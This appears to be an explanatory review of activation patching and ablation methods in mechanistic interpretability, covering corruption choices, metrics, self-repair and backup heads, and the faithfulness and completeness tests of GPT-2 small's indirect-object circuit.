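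However, the logit difference can reward a patch that simply damages the model. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so any damage that makes the predictions more uniform reduces this preference. In an invented example, "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 logits in the clean run. In the corrupted run, "Rome" has a logit of 12 and "Paris" 8, relative to the average over the vocabulary. A harmful patch halves both, to 6 and 4. The logit difference rises from −4 to −2, which gives a score of

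$$\frac{-2 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 0.25,$$

although the patch has made "Paris" score lower than before. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer separately.

Lu and colleagues found that restoring one component of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model, raised the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 0.463 on average. The right answer's logit rose by 0.394 and the wrong answer's fell by 0.069, so about 85% of the gain came from the right answer. Copying in the component's contribution from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.032), so the gain depended on the particular fact.

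The right answer also became more probable in 67.2% of the cases, but never became the model's top prediction, so measuring accuracy would have shown no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda see this problem in metrics based on accuracy or rank, which can miss many useful contributions and then attribute the whole effect to the one that crosses the threshold. These metrics are better suited to checking a finished circuit.

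Log probability is less distorted than probability, but it hardly changes once the probability is high. A rise from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1 to the log probability, but would add about 2.4 to the logit difference if there were only two possible answers. Like probability, log probability also doesn't show whether a component promotes "Mary" specifically or all names.

KL divergence is useful when researchers care about the whole output, or when there is no obvious wrong answer to compare with, but it also registers changes unrelated to the task. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) points out that some versions measure only the distance from the corrupted distribution, so they can give a high score to a change that moves the output away from both the corrupted and the clean distribution. The paper corrects this by subtracting the distance from the clean distribution, and finds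 that the corrected metric performs much like the logit difference.

Dividing by a small number can inflate an effect, as may have happened in Kwon and colleagues' figures for Qwen3. Zhang and Nanda saw this with a metric, taken from an earlier study of arithmetic, that divides the change in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. With swaps this probability is usually tiny, so the metric produced an extremely sharp peak. *Trust, but Don't Verify* limits the influence of extreme values for this reason.

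Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics give conflicting results.

### Which words should change?

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2, they found at most one of the three Name Movers. They then left S2 unchanged and corrupted S1 and IO, either with noise or by replacing both with unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, John gave a drink to". The table lists the heads they detected with each method. A minus sign marks heads that made the right answer less likely when restored.

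| Corruption | Metric | S2 corrupted | S1 and IO corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, −10.7, −11.10 |
| Swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7 | 9.9 |
| Swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, −10.7, −11.10 |
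| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, −0.10, −10.7, −11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, −0.10, −10.7, −11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

Corrupting S1 and IO reveals all three Name Movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), except when the corruption swaps tokens and the metric is probability. It reveals none of the S-Inhibition heads, but corrupting S2 reveals three of them (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10).

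This is because the name "Mary" doesn't occur in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, John gave a drink to". Restoring the S-Inhibition heads could at best direct the Name Movers to the position where "Mary" used to be, and they would copy "Alice" from there. Only restoring a head that already carries the name "Mary" can bring it back.

When only S2 changes, both names are still in the sentence, so the patch only has to restore the signal that selects between them. Each S-Inhibition head can influence all the Name Movers, while each Name Mover adds only its own share to the answer, which may be why two of the three Name Movers fell below the threshold.

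A corrupted prompt therefore defines a question about the model. Heimersheim and Nanda list what different changes trace in the indirect-object task. Applied to the sentence about Mary and John, their examples become:

| Corrupted sentence | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | The indirect object's name and its position |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | The indirect object's name but not its position |
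| When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to | Where the model represents the names |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to | Whether a name is repeated at all |
| When Alice and Tom went to the store, Emma gave a drink to | All the components that matter for the task |

In the second sentence, the indirect object still comes first, so the position signal that directs the Name Movers is the same in both runs. Restoring it would change nothing. A researcher who used only this contrast would miss the stronger of the two signals Wang and colleagues found.

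In factual recall, what a patching experiment traces also depends on how the two prompts differ. For "The Colosseum is in", changing the landmark to the Louvre traces how the model recalls a location, while translating the prompt into Italian traces where the model represents the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" can help find what determines which attribute the model retrieves.

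*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) changes two parts of a prompt separately to trace how a model processes each one. The model is asked to complete "The number of a's in apple is", where the right answer is 1. Changing the word to "ada" traces how the model processes the word, and changing the letter to "p" traces how it processes the requested letter. Either change alone makes the right answer 2, and both together make it 0.

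*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for localisation methods, fixes a corrupted version of every prompt in advance because the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. Otherwise, two methods could produce different circuits simply because they were tested on different tasks. For researchers who are still looking for components, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes to the prompt, which help show what each component tracks. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several sets of tokens.

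### One layer or several?

Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time because restoring single layers had little effect. To test how much restoring layers together contributes to the peak, Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP in GPT-2 XL separately and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. For a window of five centred on layer 4, for example, they summed the separate effects of layers 2 to 6. If the layers acted independently, restoring all five together would have about the same effect as this sum.

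With noise and probability, as in the original tracing, restoring the layers together gave higher peaks:

| Window | Peak relative to the summed single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

Restoring single layers produced a fairly weak peak at layer 15. Across other metrics and corruptions, restoring windows of layers typically raised the peak by at least 20%.

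Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of MLPs has a larger effect than restoring them one at a time. When only one MLP is restored, the later ones still receive a partly corrupted state and may add more wrong information. Restoring a window prevents this within the window because it replaces the outputs of all the MLPs in it. The layers may also perform a computation together that none can perform alone. In that case, the larger effect reflects something real about the model, but it can't be attributed to any single layer.

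In an invented example, restoring layer 15 or layer 16 alone raises the answer's probability by 1 percentage point, and restoring both raises it by 3. The additional point comes from the interaction between the layers, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider removing interactions by changing the unit of analysis, but conclude that this has predictable failure modes of its own.

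Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows of adjacent layers only if the single-layer effects are small. A result from a window should count as evidence about the whole window. Reporting the sum of the single-layer effects next to it would show how much of the result depends on the layers acting together.

The same question arises within a single layer in newer *mixture-of-experts* models, where each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 per token. Lu and colleagues corrupted the subject with noise and restored the combined output of the experts in layer 44 at the final position, which raised the logit difference by 0.901. Restoring only expert 69's contribution raised it by 0.463, as mentioned earlier, which is 51% of the gain from restoring the combined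 output.

They got a different result in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts at a time. The expert they selected in layer 19 contributed less than the other active expert, but the selected pair did better on average than other pairs from the same layer. Restoring a whole layer can't distinguish these situations.

Lu and colleagues also selected the layer on 128 facts and measured its effect on 128 others, to avoid choosing one by chance. Layer 44 of Qwen3 still had the largest effect on the second set. In Mixtral, layer 21 had a slightly larger gain (0.496) than the selected layer 19 (0.457), so they describe the location as a broader band of middle layers.

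### Recommended defaults

The table combines the advice of Zhang and Nanda and of Heimersheim and Nanda with warning signs from the experiments above.

| Choice | Default | Exception | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Swap in a similar word of equal token length | Noise, averaged over several draws, if no aligned swap exists | The corrupted run produces garbled text, or still gives the right answer |
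| Metric | Logit difference | KL divergence for the whole output, or accuracy to check a finished circuit | The logit difference rises but the right answer's own logit does not |
| Tokens | Several small changes, one at a time | Change all the relevant words to check a complete circuit | Components known to matter are missing from the map |
| Unit | One layer or head | A window of layers if single effects are small | The window's effect is much larger than the sum of its layers' effects |

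Kulumba and colleagues' work on Gaperon-8B is the most direct retest of the advice on corruption in a recent model. The advice held up for early layers, but following it made little difference in later ones. The evidence on metrics is less direct, because Lu and colleagues checked what accounted for a logit difference in Qwen3 but did not compare the maps that different metrics produce.

Nobody seems to have done a comparable retest of the advice on tokens or windows, which still rests mainly on GPT-2 and GPT-J. But results can depend on the setup in other models too. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed two settings of an automatic circuit search in an instruction-tuned Llama model, including how it replaced activations. When the task was to complete a year with a larger number, the resulting circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical one, where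 1 means identical.

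## What does restoring an activation show that removing it does not?

Researchers can patch in two directions. In *denoising*, they copy a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the right answer comes back. In *noising*, they do the reverse, copying a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the right answer is lost. Causal tracing is a form of denoising, while the path patching that Wang and colleagues used is a form of noising.

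Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is *sufficient* to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is *necessary* to maintain it. Passing one test does not imply passing the other. Sufficiency and necessity are both relative to the contrast between the two prompts. If restoring the clean state at "le" brings back "Seattle", that state is sufficient given everything the two runs share, including the words "is in downtown". The same state might have no effect in a run on unrelated text.

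### OR and AND

Suppose component C reads from components A and B, and only C directly affects the output. A and B are on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run. The model gives the right answer when C is on.

| Experiment | C = A OR B | C = A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the answer returns | 1 AND 0 = 0, so nothing changes |
| Remove A from the clean run | 0 OR 1 = 1, so nothing changes | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the answer is lost |

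The same holds for B. Restoring one input at a time finds both inputs to an OR and neither input to an AND, while removing one at a time does the reverse. Both methods find C.

Whether two components form an OR or an AND depends on which answer we ask about. Suppose C is on when either A or B is on, and the model says "Mary" when C is on and "John" when C is off. Copying A from the "Mary" prompt into the "John" prompt produces "Mary", so A's state is sufficient for "Mary". The same run shows that "John" requires A to be off. It also requires B to be off, so the two components form an AND for "John". When both prompts have a proper answer, every patched run is a denoising experiment for one answer and a noising experiment for the other. If each prompt also serves as both the clean and the corrupted prompt, as in Zhang and Nanda's factual pairs, the two directions use the same patched runs.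 The choice of direction matters more when the corrupted prompt has no proper answer because it contains noise or three unrelated names.

The indirect-object circuit works roughly like an AND gate, because a Name Mover head needs both the name and the signal that directs its attention to that name. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads alone therefore cannot bring back the answer "Mary" when the corrupted sentence doesn't contain her name. Removing their signal from the clean run still impairs the circuit, which is how Wang and colleagues found those heads.

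Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Head 0.0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output leaves a random word in the place of "Peace", and restoring "Peace" leaves a random word before it. Restoring the neuron is enough to recover "Prize" because the model computed its clean value from clean versions of everything earlier.

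Denoising therefore finds a *cross-section* of a circuit, a set of components or connections that together carry everything the later parts depend on. In the Nobel example, restoring the connection from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to recover "Prize". A researcher who instead corrupts as much as possible without losing "Prize" has to leave the whole circuit clean, which includes those two connections and the one from the head to the neuron.

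Heimersheim and Nanda add that denoising tends to miss components and noising tends to find a great many. Using prompts that differ only slightly reduces both problems, because a restored component is then less likely to lack another component it needs, and removing a component also removes less unrelated information.

### The Backup Name Movers

Noising has the opposite weakness, which Wang and colleagues encountered in GPT-2 small. They *ablated* all three Name Movers, the heads that write the indirect object's name to the output, to check that they had not missed any copies. Ablating a component means removing its information by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. They used the average over three-name sentences.

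The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.2 logits. By this measure, the heads that write the answer hardly matter.

Wang and colleagues then repeated their search for heads with a direct effect on the output, this time in the ablated model. They called the eight with the strongest effect Backup Name Movers. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like Name Movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One attends more to the first "John" and copies it, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses, here the second "John". At least these last four must behave differently after the ablation if they help the model choose "Mary".

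A standard search that ablates one head at a time would probably miss the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 other heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head with a probability of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking the heads by how much their effects grew after the three Name Movers were removed raised this probability to 0.94, but this method requires researchers to know which heads to remove first.

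Wang and colleagues conjectured that the backups come from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. A model trained this way might learn not to rely on any single component. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without any dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2.

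### How common is self-repair?

McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall with prompts from CounterFact. They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its *total effect*, which is how much that logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. They used 15 replacement prompts to reduce noise. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because this ablation also removes information that later layers use. For most layers and prompts it was smaller, and the two measures were only weakly correlated.

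In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, lowered it less. Later layers can thus compensate either by raising the answer's logit more or by lowering it less. Citing this study, Heimersheim and Nanda say that compensation typically restores about 70% of the lost contribution. When the effect is large, the remaining 30% is usually still visible.

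Ablating a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and CounterFact is a narrow set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text from the models' training data, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

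Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the original effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, and identified two mechanisms that partly explain it.

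One is the normalisation step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller factor $S'$, which amplifies everything that is left. When no other component responds to the ablation, the change in the logit is

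$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the self-repair is 0.19 even though no other head or MLP has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. The effect depends on the kind of ablation. For head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, $S/S'$ was above 1 in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, and in 100% when they set it to zero.

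The other mechanism involves small sets of MLP neurons that partly erase what earlier components have written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 of it, removing the head also removes what the neurons were responding to, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The self-repair is 0.7, although the neurons apply the same rule before and after the removal.

### Repair, or opposition that goes away?

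Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair generally works like these neurons. They say the components that seem to compensate already respond to the ablated component in the intact model, usually by opposing it. A single ablation can't test this because it compares only one altered state with the normal one. A backup that switches on when a signal disappears therefore looks the same as a component whose output changes in proportion to the signal.

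They therefore vary the signal gradually. Take two prompts with opposite answers, and let $a$ and $a'$ be a component's activations on them. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, they set the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

The *dose* $\lambda$ is 1 for the original activation, −1 for the activation from the other prompt and 0 for their midpoint. Any ablation corresponds to some dose, but the researcher doesn't control which. If the activation is 4 on the original prompt and 2 on the other, setting it to zero corresponds to a dose of −3, well past the dose of −1 that corresponds to the opposite answer. Ahmad and colleagues argue that earlier studies of self-repair therefore mixed very different doses.

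They tested the account on the indirect-object circuit, using pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. They varied Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9, which they call the core. The experiment has three steps for each dose and each later head.

1. Run the original sentence with the core set to the chosen dose, and record the logit difference.
2. Run the partner sentence with its core set to the same dose, so that the two cores lie equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides. Save the later head's output.
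3. Repeat the first run with the later head's output replaced by the saved one. The fall in the logit difference is the head's contribution at that dose.

They fitted a straight line to the contribution $E_r$ of each head $r$:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Ahmad and colleagues call a head a *counterweight* if its slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, meaning that it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A head with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes the signal on. Ten heads lay in the two layers after the core, where the intervention could reach them.

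| Head | Class | Slope | Counts as following the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | Backup Name Mover | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | Backup Name Mover | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | not in the original circuit | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.9 | Backup Name Mover | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | −0.018 | yes |
| 11.10 | Negative Name Mover | −0.035 | no, curved |
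| 10.6 | Backup Name Mover | −0.012 | no, nearly flat |
| 10.1 | Backup Name Mover | −0.004 | no, nearly flat |

All seven heads that follow the line are counterweights. Reducing the dose from 1 to 0 raises head 10.7's contribution by 0.886 logits, far more than any other head's. This fits the head's role in copy suppression, since it has less to suppress when the Name Movers promote "Mary" less. Head 11.10 has a curved response because it responds to the core largely through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues varied 10.7 together with the core, 11.10's response became nearly straight.

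They conclude that the backup behaviour in this circuit is the release of an influence already present in the intact model. The result is convincing for head 10.7, but less so for the Backup Name Movers. Only four of the original eight follow the line, and their slopes add up to about a quarter of a logit. Two others barely respond, and the last two, heads 9.0 and 9.7, could not be tested because they are in the same layer as the core. The experiment also varied two of the three Name Movers, whereas Wang and colleagues had removed all three.

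The straight line is an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it to doses of 1, 0 and −1, and it predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well. Because those two doses lie between the fitted ones, the test shows that the response is smooth but doesn't rule out a gentle curve. Outside the range from −1 to 1, the response levels off.

They also applied the method to true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Of the 81 neurons and other small units they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. They had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may not hold for other units. In these models, a curve through the three fitted points predicted the results at intermediate doses better than the line did, although the curvature was small. Normalisation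 explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Moving an activation towards its value on another prompt may not shorten the residual stream as much as deleting the activation does, which may explain part of the difference.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that suppression and backup are partly separate processes. In Pythia-410M, it removed ten heads that retrieve earlier information, one after another. Copy suppression fell almost to zero, as the counterweight account predicts, while the backup heads contributed more. It then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads still contributed more, but the backup heads contributed about the same as before, or slightly less. Whatever makes these backup heads respond must therefore reach them at least partly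 by an indirect route.

Ablation understates the importance of the Name Movers even if every compensating component turns out to be a counterweight, because the model still keeps its answer. The counterweight account does change which experiments make sense, since researchers could look for these components in the intact model without ablating anything first.

### When patching and ablation measure different things

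Patching and ablation can disagree even if no component responds to the intervention. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves this for a simplified model. The model makes a yes-or-no decision based on the sign of a score $s(x)$, which is positive on prompt $x_A$ and negative on prompt $x_B$. Component $i$ adds $\beta_i \alpha_i(x)$ to the score, where $\alpha_i(x)$ is how active the component is on prompt $x$ and $\beta_i$ is how strongly this activity affects the score.

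The theorem makes three assumptions: the components' contributions add up in the residual stream, the score is a linear function of that sum (plus a constant), and changing one component leaves all the others unchanged. Copying component $i$ from $x_A$ into the run on $x_B$ then changes the score by

$$\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)],$$

while deleting the component from the run on $x_B$ changes it by

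$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activity differs between the two prompts, while the effect of deleting it depends on its level of activity on one of them. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

In a version of Khemais's example with two components, both have $\beta = 1$, an activity of 1 on $x_A$ and an activity of −½ on $x_B$. The scores are 1 + 1 = 2 on $x_A$ and −½ − ½ = −1 on $x_B$. Patching either component's activity from $x_A$ into $x_B$ raises the score from −1 to 0.5, so each component is sufficient to reverse the decision. Deleting either one on $x_B$ raises the score only to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged, so neither component is necessary to keep it.

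Conversely, deleting a component can change the decision when patching it has no effect. If a component contributes −2 on both prompts and the rest of the model contributes 1 on $x_B$, the score there is −1. Patching the component changes nothing because its contribution is the same on both prompts, but deleting it raises the score to 1 and reverses the decision. A real example is the relation heads in Pythia-2.8b, which swapping subjects mostly misses.

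The theorem compares patching with deletion, not denoising with noising. In this additive model, copying a component from $x_B$ into $x_A$ changes the score by as much as copying it from $x_A$ into $x_B$, with the opposite sign. The two directions can still differ in whether they reverse the decision. In the example with two components, copying one from $x_B$ into $x_A$ lowers the score from 2 to 0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged, while the reverse patch changes the decision on $x_B$. Comparing effect sizes avoids this problem. If those sizes also differ between the two directions, the components must interact, as in an AND or an OR.

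Khemais checked the disagreement in a small transformer trained on an artificial lookup task. Patching one MLP output typically restored 104% of the difference between the two prompts and reversed the answer in 85% of cases. The model still answered 57% of the affected prompts correctly after Khemais deleted the relevant part of that MLP's weights.

Real language models violate the third assumption in particular. Ablating a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, and usually the MLP's output. In Khemais's small transformers, the simplified model predicted the effects of ablation less accurately when such interactions were larger. The formulas are therefore best read as showing that disagreement can occur without self-repair, but they can't show how much of the disagreement in GPT-2 small comes from it.

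### What to report when the directions disagree

A report should give both effects as changes in the logit difference, along with the two prompts and the value that replaced the original activation. For example, "Ablating the Name Movers lowers the logit difference by 5%" is incomplete without saying that the replacement was an average over three-name sentences. A different replacement, which would be a different dose in Ahmad and colleagues' terms, could give a different number.

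If restoring a component recovers the behaviour but removing it does little, the component is sufficient for this contrast but not individually necessary. It may have a backup, or a later component that normally opposes it may have weakened. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring the direct effects of later components before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did, or by ablating the suspected backups together with the original component. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backups as an OR gate, but compensation is usually partial, so the size of the remaining effect is also worth reporting.

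If removing a component impairs the behaviour but restoring it alone has no effect, the component may be part of an AND, where the behaviour needs several components at once. Restoring it together with other candidates would test this. The ablation may also have removed something that both prompts need, or pushed the activation to an abnormal value. Replacing the activation with its value from a closely matched prompt would help to rule out these two explanations.

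The main result about factual recall is the same whether activations are restored or removed, because Meng and colleagues' restorations and Geva and colleagues' attention knockout both point to the last subject token. The Name Movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) are a harder case because they have a large direct effect on the output, yet removing them barely impairs the model. A claim that they "find" the indirect object should therefore mention the heads that take over when they are removed.

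## Does the indirect-object circuit pass its tests?

The backward search that Wang and colleagues used to build their circuit can miss heads or include unnecessary ones, so they also tested the whole circuit against three criteria they proposed: faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

### Running the circuit alone

To run the circuit $C$ alone, the researchers replace the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over three-name sentences. Heads in the circuit keep their real output only at the positions where the circuit uses them, and all the MLPs keep running. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference between the indirect object and the subject in this reduced model, and $F(M)$ is the same average for the full model $M$.

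*Faithfulness* is the gap between the two:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|.$$

The full model has a logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit falls 0.46 short, so the circuit recovers 87% of the difference. A smaller gap is better, but most later papers report a ratio instead, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

Because $F$ is an average, a circuit can be faithful without matching the model on any particular sentence. If the circuit's logit difference were 2 higher than the model's on half the sentences and 2 lower on the other half, the gap between their averages would be zero.

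### Two circuits in parallel

A faithful circuit can also leave out much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical, separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and combines their results with an OR. If the logit difference is 3 when at least one circuit works and 0 when neither does, $C_1$ alone scores 3, the same as the full model, even though it leaves out $C_2$.

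The *completeness* criterion detects this by removing the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

A circuit is complete if this number is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In the example, suppose the proposed circuit is $C_1$ and we remove all of it. The circuit is now empty and scores 0, but the model still has $C_2$ and scores 3, so the incompleteness is 3.

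A circuit could pass this test trivially by including every head in the model. *Minimality* therefore requires each head $v$ to make a difference once some set $K$ of other heads is gone:

$$\text{minimality}(v, K) = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

Suppose the circuit is $C_1$ and $C_2$ together, and $v$ is a head in $C_1$. Removing $v$ alone doesn't change the score because $C_2$ still works. If we first remove $C_2$, removing $v$ lowers the score from 3 to 0, so $v$ belongs in the circuit. Removing a head unrelated to the task would make no difference, whichever set $K$ we removed first.

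### The results, and a smaller circuit that scores better

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, each scoring at least 1% of the original logit difference, or about 0.04 logits. The test is easy to pass because the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each head to bring out its contribution. Still, the result shows that no head in the circuit is entirely irrelevant.

Completeness is harder to establish because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes such as all the Name Movers, produced only small differences between the circuit and the model. They also built sets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible. For some of these sets, the difference, called incompleteness, was as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

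With such a set removed, the circuit and the model differ only in whether the heads outside the circuit are active, so those heads must be able to change the result by about 3 logits. The greedy sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common. Removing an unusual combination of heads may put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text, so we can't infer from the 3.09 how much the outside heads contribute when no heads are removed.

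For comparison, the researchers assembled a naive circuit of 13 heads. It has the three Name Movers, the four S-Inhibition heads, and two heads each from the Induction, Duplicate Token and Previous Token classes. It contains no Negative or Backup Name Movers.

| Test | 26-head circuit | 13-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from the full model (faithfulness) | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Incompleteness, random sets and whole classes | small | large |
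| Incompleteness, greedy sets | up to 3.09 | similarly large |

The naive circuit is half the size of the full circuit and closer to the model's performance. Leaving out the Negative Name Movers raises the logit difference while leaving out helpful heads lowers it, so the omissions probably cancel to some extent. If we judged circuits by faithfulness alone, we would prefer the one that omits two classes of heads known to affect the answer. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes from both the model and the naive circuit exposes the omission, because the model then does much better than the circuit. Both circuits fail the greedy test about equally, so we can't use it to decide which is the better account.

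### What replaces the missing heads?

The faithfulness score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues replaced outputs with averages because setting them to zero gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's usual output as a constant background. An average over three-name sentences keeps this background, including the information that a head is writing a name, but removes the information about which name it is.

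Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned in 2024 that measures of circuit faithfulness are not robust. Zhang and colleagues, who cite them for the finding that faithfulness depends greatly on the ablation method, provide an example with the 26-head circuit itself. They replaced the outputs of the missing heads in three ways: with an average over three-name sentences, with the output on one such sentence (resample ablation), and with constants trained to bring the circuit's predictions as close as possible to the model's. Their score subtracts the result for an empty circuit, in which everything is ablated:

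$$\frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}.$$

They did the same for several other circuits, including some for a second task, in which a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Average | One other sentence | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, the 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Indirect object, found automatically | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
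| Python documentation, found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Python documentation, found automatically | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |

The same 26 heads recover 96% of the model's performance when the other heads' outputs are replaced with averages, and 64% with resample ablation. An average blends many names, so it favours none of them. Resample ablation instead replaces each output with one from an unrelated sentence, which carries specific information that can distort what the remaining heads compute. Zhang and colleagues' substitute sentences may also mention a different place and object, so this ablation changes more than the names.

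Resampling is sometimes the easier test. The automatically found documentation circuit in the last row scores better with resampling than with averages. The indirect-object circuit in the second row scores almost exactly 1 with resampling, but its logit difference is far too large with averages. Zhang and colleagues chose this circuit's size by requiring a good score under resampling, which partly explains its success there.

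Similar ablations can give somewhat different scores. Both papers used averages over three-name sentences, but one reports 87% and the other 96%. The gap presumably comes from the choice of sentences and other details. Subtracting the empty circuit is unlikely to explain it, since the empty circuit would need a logit difference of about −7 to turn 87% into 95.6%.

These scores measure different things, so none of them is the true one. Averaging tests whether the circuit can do the task when the other heads supply a typical background, and resampling tests whether it can do so while they process something else. The claim that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies that averages over three-name sentences replaced the other heads' outputs.

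### Is GPT-2 small right 99% of the time, or 80%?

Papers also disagree about how well the full model does the task. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small prefers the indirect object in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% and describes this as within the range Wang and colleagues found.

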